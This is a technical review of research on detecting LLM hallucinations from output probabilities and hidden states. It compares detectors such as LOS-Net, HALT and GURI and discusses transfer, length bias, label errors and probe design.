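LOS-Net and HALT both discard the names of the candidate tokens. In *Gray-box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors without these names cannot distinguish certain cases. In the Jupiter example, an even split between "big" and "huge" gives the detector the same input as one between "big" and "small", so it has to return the same score, even with a larger network or more training data.

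The logic is sound, but it strictly applies only when two answers have exactly the same probabilities throughout. A 100-token answer with ten candidates per token has 1,000 probabilities, so exact matches must be extremely rare. Only experiments can show whether the names improve predictions on real answers.

GURI adds the names in the following way:

1. Give every piece of text in a fixed vocabulary a code, which is a list of 3,072 random numbers that never changes.
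2. Split each candidate token into these pieces, average their codes and rescale the result to a length of one.
3. Feed the code and the candidate's log-probability to a small network, which returns a single number.
4. Do the same for the written token, using another small network.
5. Pass these numbers, in place of the probabilities, to a transformer that follows the design of LOS-Net.

The vocabulary comes from Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and is the same for every model tested. "Canberra" therefore has the same code whether the candidate comes from Llama or GPT-4.1, so the method can be used with closed models whose leading candidates are available.

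Goldshtein and colleagues tested GURI on three open models (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3 8B) and on GPT-4.1, using ten candidates per token. The models answered questions from HotpotQA and TriviaQA without documents. For Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, they were given a relevant passage. The table shows AUROCs, averaged over the three models in the case of the open models. The confidence score is the mean, minimum or maximum of the written tokens' probabilities or log-probabilities, whichever worked best on validation data.

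| Questions | Open models, confidence | Open models, LOS-Net | Open models, GURI | GPT-4.1, LOS-Net | GPT-4.1, GURI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.751 | 0.825 | 0.642 | 0.701 |
| Natural Questions | 0.559 | 0.647 | 0.749 | 0.655 | 0.736 |
| TriviaQA | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.799 | 0.725 | 0.718 |
| Mean | 0.602 | 0.721 | 0.791 | 0.674 | 0.718 |

GURI beat LOS-Net by 2 to 12 points on all nine combinations of open model and dataset. With GPT-4.1, it led by about six points on HotpotQA and eight on Natural Questions but trailed by 0.7 points on TriviaQA. Its lead with the open models was also smallest on TriviaQA. Goldshtein and colleagues do not explain why.

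The experiment's design may have inflated the gains on the open models. The researchers prevented these models from stopping, so every response had 100 tokens, including whatever followed the natural end of the answer. GURI received all of this text, and the labelling rule counted a response as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it. The confidence score was also computed by averaging or searching over all 100 tokens, which makes it a poor representative of untrained scores. The mean gain was 7.0 points on the open models and 4.5 on the GPT-4.1 responses, which did not have this problem.

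### Does GURI detect uncertainty or subject matter?

Random codes had a higher average than pretrained embeddings for all nine pairs, with an overall mean AUROC of 0.791 against 0.777. Goldshtein and colleagues had expected the embeddings to help a detector tell harmless alternatives from contradictory ones. Pretrained embeddings are vectors from a trained language model that place words with related meanings, such as "big" and "huge", close together.

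The comparison is not quite fair because the researchers normalised the length of the random codes but not that of the embeddings. They also tried only one set of random codes. Even so, the embeddings were clearly unnecessary, which casts doubt on the explanation based on "big" and "huge". Random codes for two different words are unrelated, whatever the words mean, so GURI would need enough training examples containing both "big" and "huge" to learn that an even split between them is harmless. With 8,000 training answers per dataset, that is possible for common words but not for most of the names in quiz answers.

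Another possibility is that GURI learns which words tend to accompany errors. If a model is bad at questions about football, a detector that recognises the names of football clubs could flag those answers without measuring uncertainty. Refusals are even easier to flag, because the labelling rule counts "I don't know" as wrong unless the response also contains the reference answer. A detector could therefore raise its AUROC by recognising the phrase.

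Goldshtein and colleagues ran two kinds of test. In the first, they retrained GURI with some of the codes removed but all the probabilities kept. A version with codes only for the alternatives matched or slightly exceeded the full detector on all nine pairs. A version with codes only for the written tokens was 0.5 to 3 points worse than the full detector but still better than LOS-Net.

This counts against the simplest version of the subject-matter explanation. If GURI relied only on what an answer was about, the words of the answer should have been enough. But the alternatives can also reveal the subject. The alternatives to "Canberra" are mostly other cities, and each written token comes with nine or ten alternatives, so they supply far more words than the answer itself. The result also depends on the type of code. When pretrained embeddings replaced random codes, the version limited to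 alternatives did 2 to 7 points worse, and on Natural Questions the written tokens became more useful than the alternatives.

In the other test, the researchers swapped the codes between tokens without changing the trained detector, so that "Canberra" might receive the code for "seven". Performance fell whether they swapped the codes of the written tokens or those of the alternatives, and in eight of nine cases it fell further for the written tokens. Swapping all the codes reduced performance by more than the two separate losses combined. GURI therefore depends on the codes, but a detector that used them to recognise risky subjects would lose performance in the same way as one that used them to recognise competing answers.

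The question alone can help predict whether a model will answer correctly, as Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) showed on TriviaQA, although that method also used the model's internal activations. Training a version of GURI on the codes without the probabilities, or a text classifier like the one Shapiro and colleagues used, could show how much of GURI's gain comes from the question. Goldshtein and colleagues report neither test, and they kept the probabilities in all their experiments with missing codes.

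## Do trained detectors work on other models and other questions?

LOS-Net, HALT and GURI all learn from answers labelled right or wrong. In most published tests, they do not work unchanged on a new model or a new kind of question, so users usually still need to label new answers. Detectors usually lose much of their accuracy on another model. Those trained on questions with supplied documents do little better than guessing on questions without them, and vice versa. Some of the detectors' accuracy on the model and questions they were trained on may also come from answer length or from errors in the labels.

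### Moves to another model

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained a detector, LOS-Net, on one model's answers and tested it on another's, using three models and three datasets. Without further training, it worked to some extent on the new model but did not beat simple probability scores. They then fine-tuned it on labelled answers from the new model for ten epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 300 or more in ordinary training. The fine-tuned detector beat the best score that needs no training in 15 of 18 transfers between models and 15 of 18 between datasets.

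These results show that earlier training helps LOS-Net in a new setting, but the detector still needs labels from that setting. The fine-tuned detector also beat a copy trained from scratch in 16 of 18 moves of each kind, but that copy was also trained for only ten epochs. Full training took 4 to 18 minutes in the six cases that Bar-Shalom and colleagues timed, so fine-tuning saves little time. Fine-tuning would be more valuable if it needed fewer labels than full training, which this comparison does not test.

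Transferring a detector unchanged did work for a different task, detecting whether a book excerpt was in a model's training data. LOS-Net beat every method that does not need a second model in 10 of 12 transfers. One possible reason is that each excerpt had the same label for every model, whereas an answer's label depends on the model that wrote it.

Shapiro and colleagues changed only the model that supplied the probabilities, keeping the responses and labels in their HUB benchmark the same. When a HALT detector trained on Llama's log-probabilities received Qwen's instead, its macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540. A detector trained on Qwen's fell from 0.627 to 0.51 when it received Llama's. Random verdicts in the right proportions would score 0.507.

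They attribute the drop to differences in calibration between models. Suppose two models rank the three Australian cities identically, but the second has sharper probabilities, as if its temperature were 0.5. The entropy is 0.71 for the first model and 0.38 for the second. A detector that learned to flag entropies above 0.5 would flag the doubtful token in the first model but not in the second.

Shapiro and colleagues report these moves only in macro-F1, which depends on a threshold, so HALT's ranking may have survived better than 0.540 suggests.

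Goldshtein and colleagues measured ranking directly. They moved GURI and LOS-Net between Gemma, Llama and Ministral without fine-tuning, which gives six moves on each of three datasets. The table shows mean AUROCs calculated from their individual results. "Own model" means the detector was trained and tested on the same model. The untrained score is the confidence score from their main comparison.

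| Questions | Untrained score | LOS-Net, own model | LOS-Net, moved | GURI, own model | GURI, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.768 | 0.559 | 0.836 | 0.678 |
| Natural Questions | 0.559 | 0.664 | 0.546 | 0.754 | 0.681 |
| TriviaQA | 0.623 | 0.774 | 0.605 | 0.807 | 0.717 |

GURI beat the transferred LOS-Net in 17 of 18 transfers, by about 12 AUROC points on average. But the transferred LOS-Net was easy to beat. It was worse on average than the untrained score and beat it in only 7 of the 18 transfers. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so poorly placed thresholds cannot explain LOS-Net's failure. In the transfer from Llama to Gemma on HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.436, which is worse than guessing.

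GURI's better result is that it also beat the untrained score in 17 of 18 transfers, but that score is a weak baseline because it includes text after the natural end of each answer. On TriviaQA, Gabriel and Wang's first-token confidence had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.79 with other models of similar size, versus an average of 0.717 for the transferred GURI. The models and labels differ, but a user without labels might do as well with first-token confidence, which is simpler.

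GURI failed only when it was trained on Ministral and tested on Llama on HotpotQA, where its AUROC was 0.497. Training on Llama and testing on Ministral gave 0.689. Goldshtein and colleagues confirmed that the detector had loaded the right token codes but could not explain the failure.

### Why the results differ

The three groups compared transferred detectors with different baselines. Shapiro and colleagues used random verdicts, Bar-Shalom and colleagues used the best of several untrained scores, including P(True), and Goldshtein and colleagues used one family of untrained scores and a rival detector that was also transferred. A detector could therefore beat the baselines in Shapiro's or Goldshtein's study but not the one in Bar-Shalom's.

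The detectors also differ in their inputs. LOS-Net and HALT receive only numbers, whose typical range varies from model to model. GURI also receives token names, coded the same way for every model, and it may transfer better because the names help it interpret the probabilities.

The names could also help for less useful reasons. Refusals, which usually count as wrong, look similar across models. Each transfer also kept the dataset fixed, so anything GURI had learned about which subjects are hard could still apply. Transferring a text-only classifier between the same models would show how much of GURI's success comes from such cues.

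*CrossHallu* (2026) tested six models on English and Arabic questions and found that entropy features were more informative and stable than features based on counts of probabilities or on changes between tokens. But for several models, the feature values for hallucinated and other answers overlapped heavily, so even stable features did not always help tell them apart.

### Moves to other questions

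Goldshtein and colleagues also moved the detectors between datasets. The table gives mean AUROCs for moves in both directions.

| Datasets | Same model? | Moves | Untrained score | LOS-Net | GURI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA and TriviaQA | Yes | 6 | 0.623 | 0.696 | 0.733 |
| HotpotQA and TriviaQA | No | 12 | 0.623 | 0.572 | 0.621 |
| Natural Questions and either other set | Yes | 12 | 0.591 | 0.530 | 0.529 |
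| Natural Questions and either other set | No | 24 | 0.591 | 0.516 | 0.510 |

Both detectors still worked when trained on HotpotQA and tested on TriviaQA, or the reverse, with the same model. LOS-Net beat the untrained score in all six of these transfers, although Bar-Shalom and colleagues had found that it couldn't do so without modification. Their datasets were less alike because they included IMDB, and there is little reason to expect a detector trained on positive or negative verdicts about film reviews to work on answers that are names.

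Transferring detectors to or from Natural Questions failed almost completely. The passages supplied with its questions may explain this. A model answering without a passage errs mostly because it lacks knowledge, while a model given one may copy the wrong phrase and be confident at every token. Because only Natural Questions had passages, the experiment can't separate this effect from other differences between the datasets.

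When both the model and the dataset changed, neither detector beat the untrained score on average. Someone who downloads a trained detector and uses it on their own system without new labels is in this situation.

### Existing text and freely generated text

HALT's results on HUB come from teacher forcing, whereas in ordinary use a model scores the answers it has just written. Shapiro and colleagues also tested HALT on Llama's own answers on five datasets absent from its training data. The table compares its AUROCs in the two settings.

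| Text | Dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Existing responses | HUB, all clusters | 0.72 |
| Existing responses | RAGTruth | 0.707 |
| Existing responses | FAVA | 0.613 |
| Llama's own answers | SQuAD | 0.90 |
| Llama's own answers | Movies | 0.66 |
| Llama's own answers | HotpotQA | 0.65 |
| Llama's own answers | CoQA | 0.65 |
| Llama's own answers | XSUM | 0.59 |

HALT works to some extent on free generation. The two groups contain different tasks, so the table can't show how much the setting matters. Measuring that would require the same questions, answered once by the scoring model and once by others.

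One reason to expect a difference is that, under teacher forcing, Llama can assign a higher probability to a different token than the one in another model's error. This can't happen with its own greedy answer, because greedy decoding always picks Llama's most probable token.

Shapiro and colleagues argue that the existing responses are not very unusual for Llama, since only about 2% of their tokens fall outside its 19 most likely candidates. But the tokens' average rank is 2.13, so Llama would often have generated a different one.

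Teacher forcing keeps the text and labels fixed, which allows a fair comparison of scoring models. It also matches the task of checking text from a model one does not control. Free generation shows whether a model's uncertainty predicts its own errors, but every new model produces new answers that need new labels.

The free-generation results also don't include a simple probability score for comparison. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the average logit of the written tokens with Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the model HALT used, and found AUROCs of 0.65 on HotpotQA and 0.75 on Movies. HALT did no better, scoring 0.65 and 0.66. Compared with SelfCheckGPT, which compares 20 sampled answers, HALT scored higher on SQuAD (0.90 to 0.65) but lower on CoQA (0.65 to 0.91).

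### Answer length as a rival explanation

A detector may appear to measure uncertainty when it mostly measures length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that length can affect both the uncertainty score and the correctness labels used to evaluate it. Whole-sequence probability makes long answers look uncertain, and labels based on word overlap tend to mark them as wrong, so the score and the labels agree because of length, regardless of whether the answers are true.

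Labelling errors that depend on answer length can raise a detector's AUROC substantially. Suppose ten answers are right and ten are wrong, with half of each group long and half short. A score that measures only length has an AUROC of 0.5. If the labelling method marks the five long right answers as wrong, only five answers are labelled right, all of them short, and ten of the fifteen labelled wrong are long. Counting ties as half, the AUROC rises to 0.83, although the score contains no information about correctness.

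Santilli and colleagues prove that any such shared bias distorts AUROC systematically, whereas label errors unrelated to the score only add noise. They also tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labelling answers, on four datasets and four models. Answer length alone was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or from the similarity of text vectors, but it ranked last when a language model judged correctness.

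*The Illusion of Progress* found that answer length still predicted errors when a judge model labeled the answers. For Mistral 7B, given five example answers, length had a mean AUROC of 0.693 on three question sets, compared with 0.635 for perplexity. For Llama 3.1 8B, length scored 0.671 and perplexity 0.784. Length may therefore be a real sign of error in some settings, perhaps because models tend to elaborate when they lack an answer. But it is a poor basis for a general detector, because changing the prompt can change the length of every answer.

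In the same paper, perplexity rose with answer length for Llama (correlation 0.84) but fell with it for Mistral (−0.42). If wrong answers tend to be longer for both models, a detector trained on one could learn a link between perplexity and error that is reversed in the other. This could contribute to the poor transfer between models, although none of the transfer experiments tested it.

Gabriel and Wang checked their score for length bias. First-token confidence was slightly lower for longer answers, with correlations of −0.11 to −0.25. Since wrong answers tend to be longer and have lower confidence, they also calculated partial correlations, which remove the linear effect of correctness from length and confidence. These were close to zero on PopQA. On TriviaQA, they were −0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral, or about 3% of the variance.

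This is good evidence that the score measures more than length. It does not directly show how well the score separates right from wrong answers of the same length, which is what a user would want to know.

In the length check by Shapiro and colleagues, length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT, and HALT's scores separated right from wrong responses at every length they examined. Length therefore can't explain most of HALT's performance on the whole benchmark. It could still matter within individual tasks, since wrong responses may be longer in one task and shorter in another, and these differences would partly cancel when the tasks are pooled. The check also did not cover the freely generated answers. In a separate study, Pawar and colleagues found that length was the strongest feature on SQuAD, the dataset where HALT did best by far.

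### Errors in the labels

Judge models reduce length bias but make their own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Progress*, three people labeled each of 200 answers, chosen to include many on which a judge model and word overlap disagreed. Agreement with the human labels was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for word overlap. Choosing difficult cases probably makes both methods look worse than they would on ordinary answers.

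Random label errors pull every detector towards 0.5. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* gives the formula

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

where p is the probability that a label is wrong. With p = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74, and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks.

The formula is exact only when right and wrong answers are equally common. If 10% of answers are wrong and 10% of labels are flipped at random, half the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and a true AUROC of 0.80 falls to about 0.65. This matters for HUB because Shapiro and colleagues agreed with about 90% of the labels they checked, and some clusters contain few right or few wrong responses.

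Systematic labelling errors can change how uncertainty estimation methods rank. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* ranked methods on many combinations of model and dataset. With the average over several judges as the reference, minimum token log-probability and perplexity each ranked in the top three in 12.5% of cases. With the labelling method that most favoured each one, the share rose to 50% for minimum token log-probability and 44% for perplexity. A developer could therefore make a method look good by choosing a labelling method that favours it.

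Relying on a single judge adds uncertainty, even if the judge is good. The same paper estimates that with one judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance can reach 0.04, and that using four judges roughly halves it. Several of the differences between detectors are smaller than 0.04, including the 0.027 by which first-token confidence beat agreement between sampled answers. Both methods in that comparison used the same labels, so some of the error cancels. But Gabriel and Wang's only judge was a Qwen model, which they acknowledge may have favoured Qwen's answers.

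Label errors are a greater risk for trained detectors because the detectors can learn them. For example, labels based on word overlap teach a classifier to flag long answers. GURI's labels have other weaknesses. A short reference answer can match part of an unrelated word, and an answer that repeats the supplied passage can receive credit without answering the question.

Patterns in a dataset can mislead in the same way. On HaluEval, for example, classifiers did well without the source text. Such patterns can also affect untrained scores. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) fine-tuned a model on facts about invented people and controlled how strongly the wording of a question was linked to an attribute such as profession. Perplexity detected hallucinations almost perfectly when there was no link, but its AUROC fell sharply as the link grew stronger. This is probably because the model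 could predict the attribute from the wording with high confidence, even for people it had not been trained on.

### What a fair test would hold out

To test whether a detector is generally useful, researchers should change the model and the dataset together and use answers that the new model wrote itself. They should make all other choices, including the threshold, on the original data. Goldshtein and colleagues followed this last rule by selecting each detector on its own validation data and then applying it everywhere. Shapiro and colleagues instead tuned HALT on all ten clusters, but they limited data leakage by using different source datasets for validation and testing. In mathematics, for example, they chose settings on one dataset and tested on three others.

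Related examples also need to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Bar-Shalom and colleagues kept all the excerpts from a book together so that LOS-Net could not succeed by recognising the book. The same should apply to answers to the same question and to questions about the same subject.

The test should also use a different labelling method from the one used in training, so that a detector gains no advantage from having learned the first method's errors. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge model against human labels before using it on a new task, and warn against using the same model as both judge and part of the detector. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* suggests calculating the AUROC for each of several judges and averaging the results. It also recommends tasks such as programming and mathematics,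 where a program can check the answer exactly.

The comparison should include the best untrained score on the new data, answer length alone, a classifier that reads only the text, and a detector trained fully on the new model. The last of these would show how much accuracy a user loses by not collecting labels.

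## Which errors leave no sign in the output distribution?

A detector that uses only output probabilities can't recognise an error whose distribution looks like that of a correct answer. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of Australia and "Paris" the same probability as the capital of France, with the remaining probability spread in the same way. Every measure of spread then has the same value for both answers. The Sydney answer is a confident error, which is a wrong answer that the model gave high probability.

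A model may make a confident error because it learned a falsehood that many training texts repeat. It may also confidently give a wrong answer to a question it usually gets right, or copy a mistake from a document in the prompt. The last two kinds of error are easier to study because researchers can produce them by changing the prompt.

### Wrong answers from models that can answer correctly

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model can answer. Their procedure has three steps:

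1. Ask a question once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5, and keep it if the model consistently gives the right answer.
2. Ask it again after an introduction that has nothing to do with the subject. One introduction is a childlike request for help with a school project, and the other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test.
3. Collect the wrong answers and measure how certain the model was of each.

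The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, without supporting documents. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Gemma 2 27B. The measures of certainty were the probability of the first answer token, the margin at that token and semantic entropy. The threshold for each measure was the value that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

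Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above this threshold. With the school-project introduction, about 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, and about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of 0.9 or more. The certainty of Gemma 2 27B's wrong answers was about the same as that of the 9B model's, or slightly higher.

These percentages are the share of errors that a detector with the same threshold would miss. Any imperfect score misses some errors, so the percentages alone aren't evidence that confident errors are a distinct group. Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced confident errors after both introductions. They measured the overlap as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. With token probability as the confidence measure, the overlap was 18–36%,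 compared with 3–13% for equally large random sets of wrong answers. Two sets of equal size with a 25% overlap share 40% of their members, so these errors are partly repeatable but also depend on the prompt.

This experiment includes only errors that disappear when the question is asked without the introduction, so asking again in another format could expose many of them. Sampling more answers to the same prompt helps less. Of three scores tested for deciding when to withhold an answer, the one based on the diversity of sampled answers let through the most errors.

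The experiment doesn't show how common such errors are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose introductions that provoke them. In the Alice and Bob story, Bob also only needs half marks to pass, so a wrong answer from him may be a likely continuation of the text. The school-project request contains no similar detail that would explain a wrong answer.

### Errors copied from the prompt

A false document can make a model more certain of a wrong answer than it was of its usual answer. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B is asked who is president of the United States. Without a document, the leading token was "Joe", with a logit of 30.6 against 25.9 for the runner-up. When the prompt stated that a fictional Oliver Trump had won the 2024 election, the leading token was the first piece of "Oliver", with a logit of 45.3 against 32.0. Applying softmax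 to the five tokens in the example gives the leading token a probability of 0.98 without the document and almost exactly 1 with it.

The main experiment used 3,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote their supporting passages to contain plausible falsehoods. Three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times without a passage, with the correct passage and with the false one. For most questions, almost none of the answers given with the false passage were correct. When a model had mostly answered a question correctly without a passage, its uncertainty stayed low even as the false passage made its answers wrong.

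### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Training on labelled answers might teach a model to recognise its confident errors. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and each had four or ten options.

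They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave the correct option, and compared it with the concentration of the distribution, which is Gabriel and Wang's first-token confidence computed over the answer options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The concentration is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but the accuracy is 0.97 if the leading option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

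The researchers added small trainable components to each model, along with a linear output that reads the last layer. They trained these on about 90% of the questions and tested them on held-out categories, such as ophthalmology in the medical set. The trained output had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the models stated in words before training.

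On academic and medical questions, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with concentration than with accuracy, by 0.12 on average, but on arithmetic it correlated more strongly with accuracy, by 0.27. The table shows the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B with four options. In a second version of the experiment, Yax and colleagues moved the output to the middle of the network.

| Questions | Position of the output | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with concentration |
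|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Last layer | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Medicine | Middle layer | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic | Last layer | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Arithmetic | Middle layer | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Arithmetic probably differs because its test questions were close to the training questions. The test questions involved multiplying by a one-digit number, and the training data included harder multiplications and other calculations with one-digit numbers. When models trained on arithmetic answered academic or medical questions, their confidence followed concentration again. Across individual questions, the further a question was from the training data, the less closely confidence tracked accuracy compared with how closely it tracked concentration.

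A short calculation helps to explain this. Suppose the leading option has probability p and is right with probability c, and the other three options share the rest equally. A predictor that knows only p and c should expect an accuracy of

cp + (1 − c)(1 − p)/3

With p = 0.97 and c = 0.8, this comes to 0.78, which is far too high whenever the leading option is wrong. The value also can't fall below 0.25 unless the leading option is right less often than a random guess. Similarly, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence on the medical questions was much too high on many questions where accuracy was close to zero, and it never fell below 0.25.

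The training could use the whole network and, in two of the three subjects, about 100,000 labelled questions, yet on unfamiliar questions it still produced something close to an entropy score. Any signal based on spread, including a new formula that combines entropy, margin and varentropy, has less information to work with, so it is unlikely to do better on confident errors.

Spread is still useful for detecting other errors, as the correlation of 0.81 on unfamiliar medical topics shows. The experiment also covers only small models answering multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. A different training method might have revealed a signal that this one did not.

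Confidence stated in words may have a similar basis. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested models that could abstain and found that their stated confidence was more closely related to whether they committed to an answer than to whether the answer was right.

### Reading the hidden states

Hidden states might contain information about truth that a measure of spread leaves out. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) ran an early test of this in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They gave each statement to a model, recorded the hidden state at one layer, and trained a small neural network to classify the statement as true or false from that state. Their method, SAPLMA, trains the network on five topics and tests it on a sixth. The paper also introduced the True-False dataset, on which Quevedo and colleagues' probability features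 later failed.

With OPT-6.7b, which has 32 layers, SAPLMA's average accuracy was 0.65 at the middle layer, 0.71 at the 20th and 0.64 at the last. At the 20th layer, its accuracy was 0.81 for cities and companies but 0.61 for animals. Comparing the statement's probability after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that" instead gave an accuracy of 0.56. With Llama 2 7B, SAPLMA's average accuracy was 0.83.

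Azaria and Mitchell took most of the statements from tables of facts and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". The results show that hidden states help separate true text from false text, but not whether they reveal errors the model itself makes with confidence.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of probe on about 25,000 long answers written by models. Both kinds estimate the probability that a token belongs to an invented name, date, citation or similar item. To label the answers, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date or other item. The linear probe takes a weighted sum of the hidden state and leaves the model unchanged. For the other kind, they also trained small adapters inside the model.

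The table shows AUROCs. LongFact contains requests for detailed factual answers, HealthBench contains medical prompts, and MATH contains mathematics problems. HealthBench and MATH were not in the training data.

| Dataset | Model | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
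| LongFact | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
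| MATH | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

In long answers, the linear probe beat the best of the three untrained scores by 9 to 23 points. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it found 59% of the invented items in the 8B model's LongFact answers, compared with 29% for entropy. One reason is that a long answer can continue in many acceptable ways, so entropy can be high even at a correct name.

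Entropy did much better on short quiz answers. For these, the scores covered only the tokens that contain the answer, which removes most of the uncertainty about phrasing. On TriviaQA, entropy, which needs no training, beat the linear probe with the 8B model, but the probe was about 11 points ahead with the 70B model.

#### Middle layers

The linear probe in that experiment reads a layer 95% of the way through the network, so its results are weak evidence about the middle layers. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that the last few layers discard signs of confidence that the model doesn't need to predict the next token. They trained a small transformer on the hidden states of one layer to predict whether an answer would be correct. One version used only the question, and the other also used the answer. The table shows AUROCs on TriviaQA.

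| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe, question only | Probe, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.812 | 0.821 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.785 | 0.873 | 0.940 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.761 | 0.839 | 0.888 |

The probe had the highest AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Bhatnagar and colleagues compared it with semantic entropy and another hidden-state method, but their main results include no score computed directly from logits. They also chose the best layer for each combination.

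Their layer-by-layer test is better evidence for the argument. On a set of web search questions, the AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B rose to 0.877 around layer 20 of 28, then declined gradually. It peaked around layer 14 of 32 for Llama 2 and layer 28 of 35 for Gemma 3. Azaria and Mitchell's results with OPT-6.7b follow a similar pattern.

Yax and colleagues found the opposite. When they moved their output from the last layer to the middle, the average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. The two experiments differ in important ways, since Yax and colleagues retrained parts of the network below the output and tried only one middle position, so the best layer may depend on the model and the training method.

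#### One logit score against a full hidden state

In *UT-ACA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared detectors for models that read only part of a very long document at a time. Their detector decides at each token whether the model needs to see more of the document. Llama 3.1 8B wrote about fictional people from biographies, and a larger model labelled each token as correct, unknown (as in "I don't know") or hallucinated. The comparison treated unknown and hallucinated tokens as one uncertain class.

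| Detector | Training | Accuracy | Uncertain tokens found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin between the top two logits | None | 55.5% | 48.1% |
| Standard deviation of the top ten logits | None | 57.4% | 35.7% |
| Best evidential classifier | Hidden states | 70.9% | 74.5% |
| UT-ACA | Hidden states and margin | 83.4% | 89.7% |

Zhou and colleagues also trained versions with some parts missing. Accuracy was 53.7% with the margin and a recurrent network, 79.0% with the hidden state alone, 80.2% with the hidden state and the margin, and 83.4% with all three parts. The margin therefore added some accuracy, but most of it came from the hidden state.

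Uncertainty is unusually hard to detect from the margin in this task because phrases such as "I don't know" are labeled uncertain but often have margins as large as those of correct answers. The hidden state came from the final layer, so the comparison provides no evidence that middle layers are better.

### When would a comparison show that the final layer has lost information?

In all these experiments, a probe on the hidden state can outperform a logit-based detector even if the logits retain all the information in the hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B multiplies a hidden state of 4,096 numbers by a matrix to produce about 128,000 logits. If every direction in the hidden state affects the logits, one can reverse the multiplication and recover the hidden state. Stolfo and colleagues found a few directions in GPT-2 Small with almost no effect on the logits, so rounding may remove a little information.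 A detector discards far more when it reduces the 128,000 logits to a single entropy or margin.

Snyder and colleagues' results illustrate that a classifier may not be able to use all the information in its input. Their classifiers did better on last-layer activations than on the complete softmax output, although the two should contain nearly the same information. A small classifier probably learns more easily from the activations because they are a shorter input.

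A network with fixed weights computes its later hidden states from its earlier ones, so the later states, taken over all the tokens, can't contain any information about the answer that the earlier ones lacked. They can, however, make that information easier for a probe to extract. A change in a probe's accuracy between layers therefore measures how accessible the information is to that probe.

To show that the last layers lose usable information, researchers would need to train classifiers on a middle layer, on the final hidden state and on the complete logits. They would have to hold the following equal:

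- the answers, the labels and the tokens that each classifier reads
- the number of training examples and the effort spent on tuning
- the type of classifier and, as far as possible, its size
- the rule for choosing settings such as the layer, which must not use the test data
- the new subjects on which they test each classifier

None of the four probe experiments meets all these conditions. Obeso and colleagues compare trained probes with untrained scores. Zhou and colleagues compare thousands of numbers from the hidden state with a single number from the logits. Azaria and Mitchell, like Bhatnagar and colleagues, use the same kind of classifier at several layers but don't train one on the logits. Adapters make the comparison even harder because they change the hidden states used as the probe's input.

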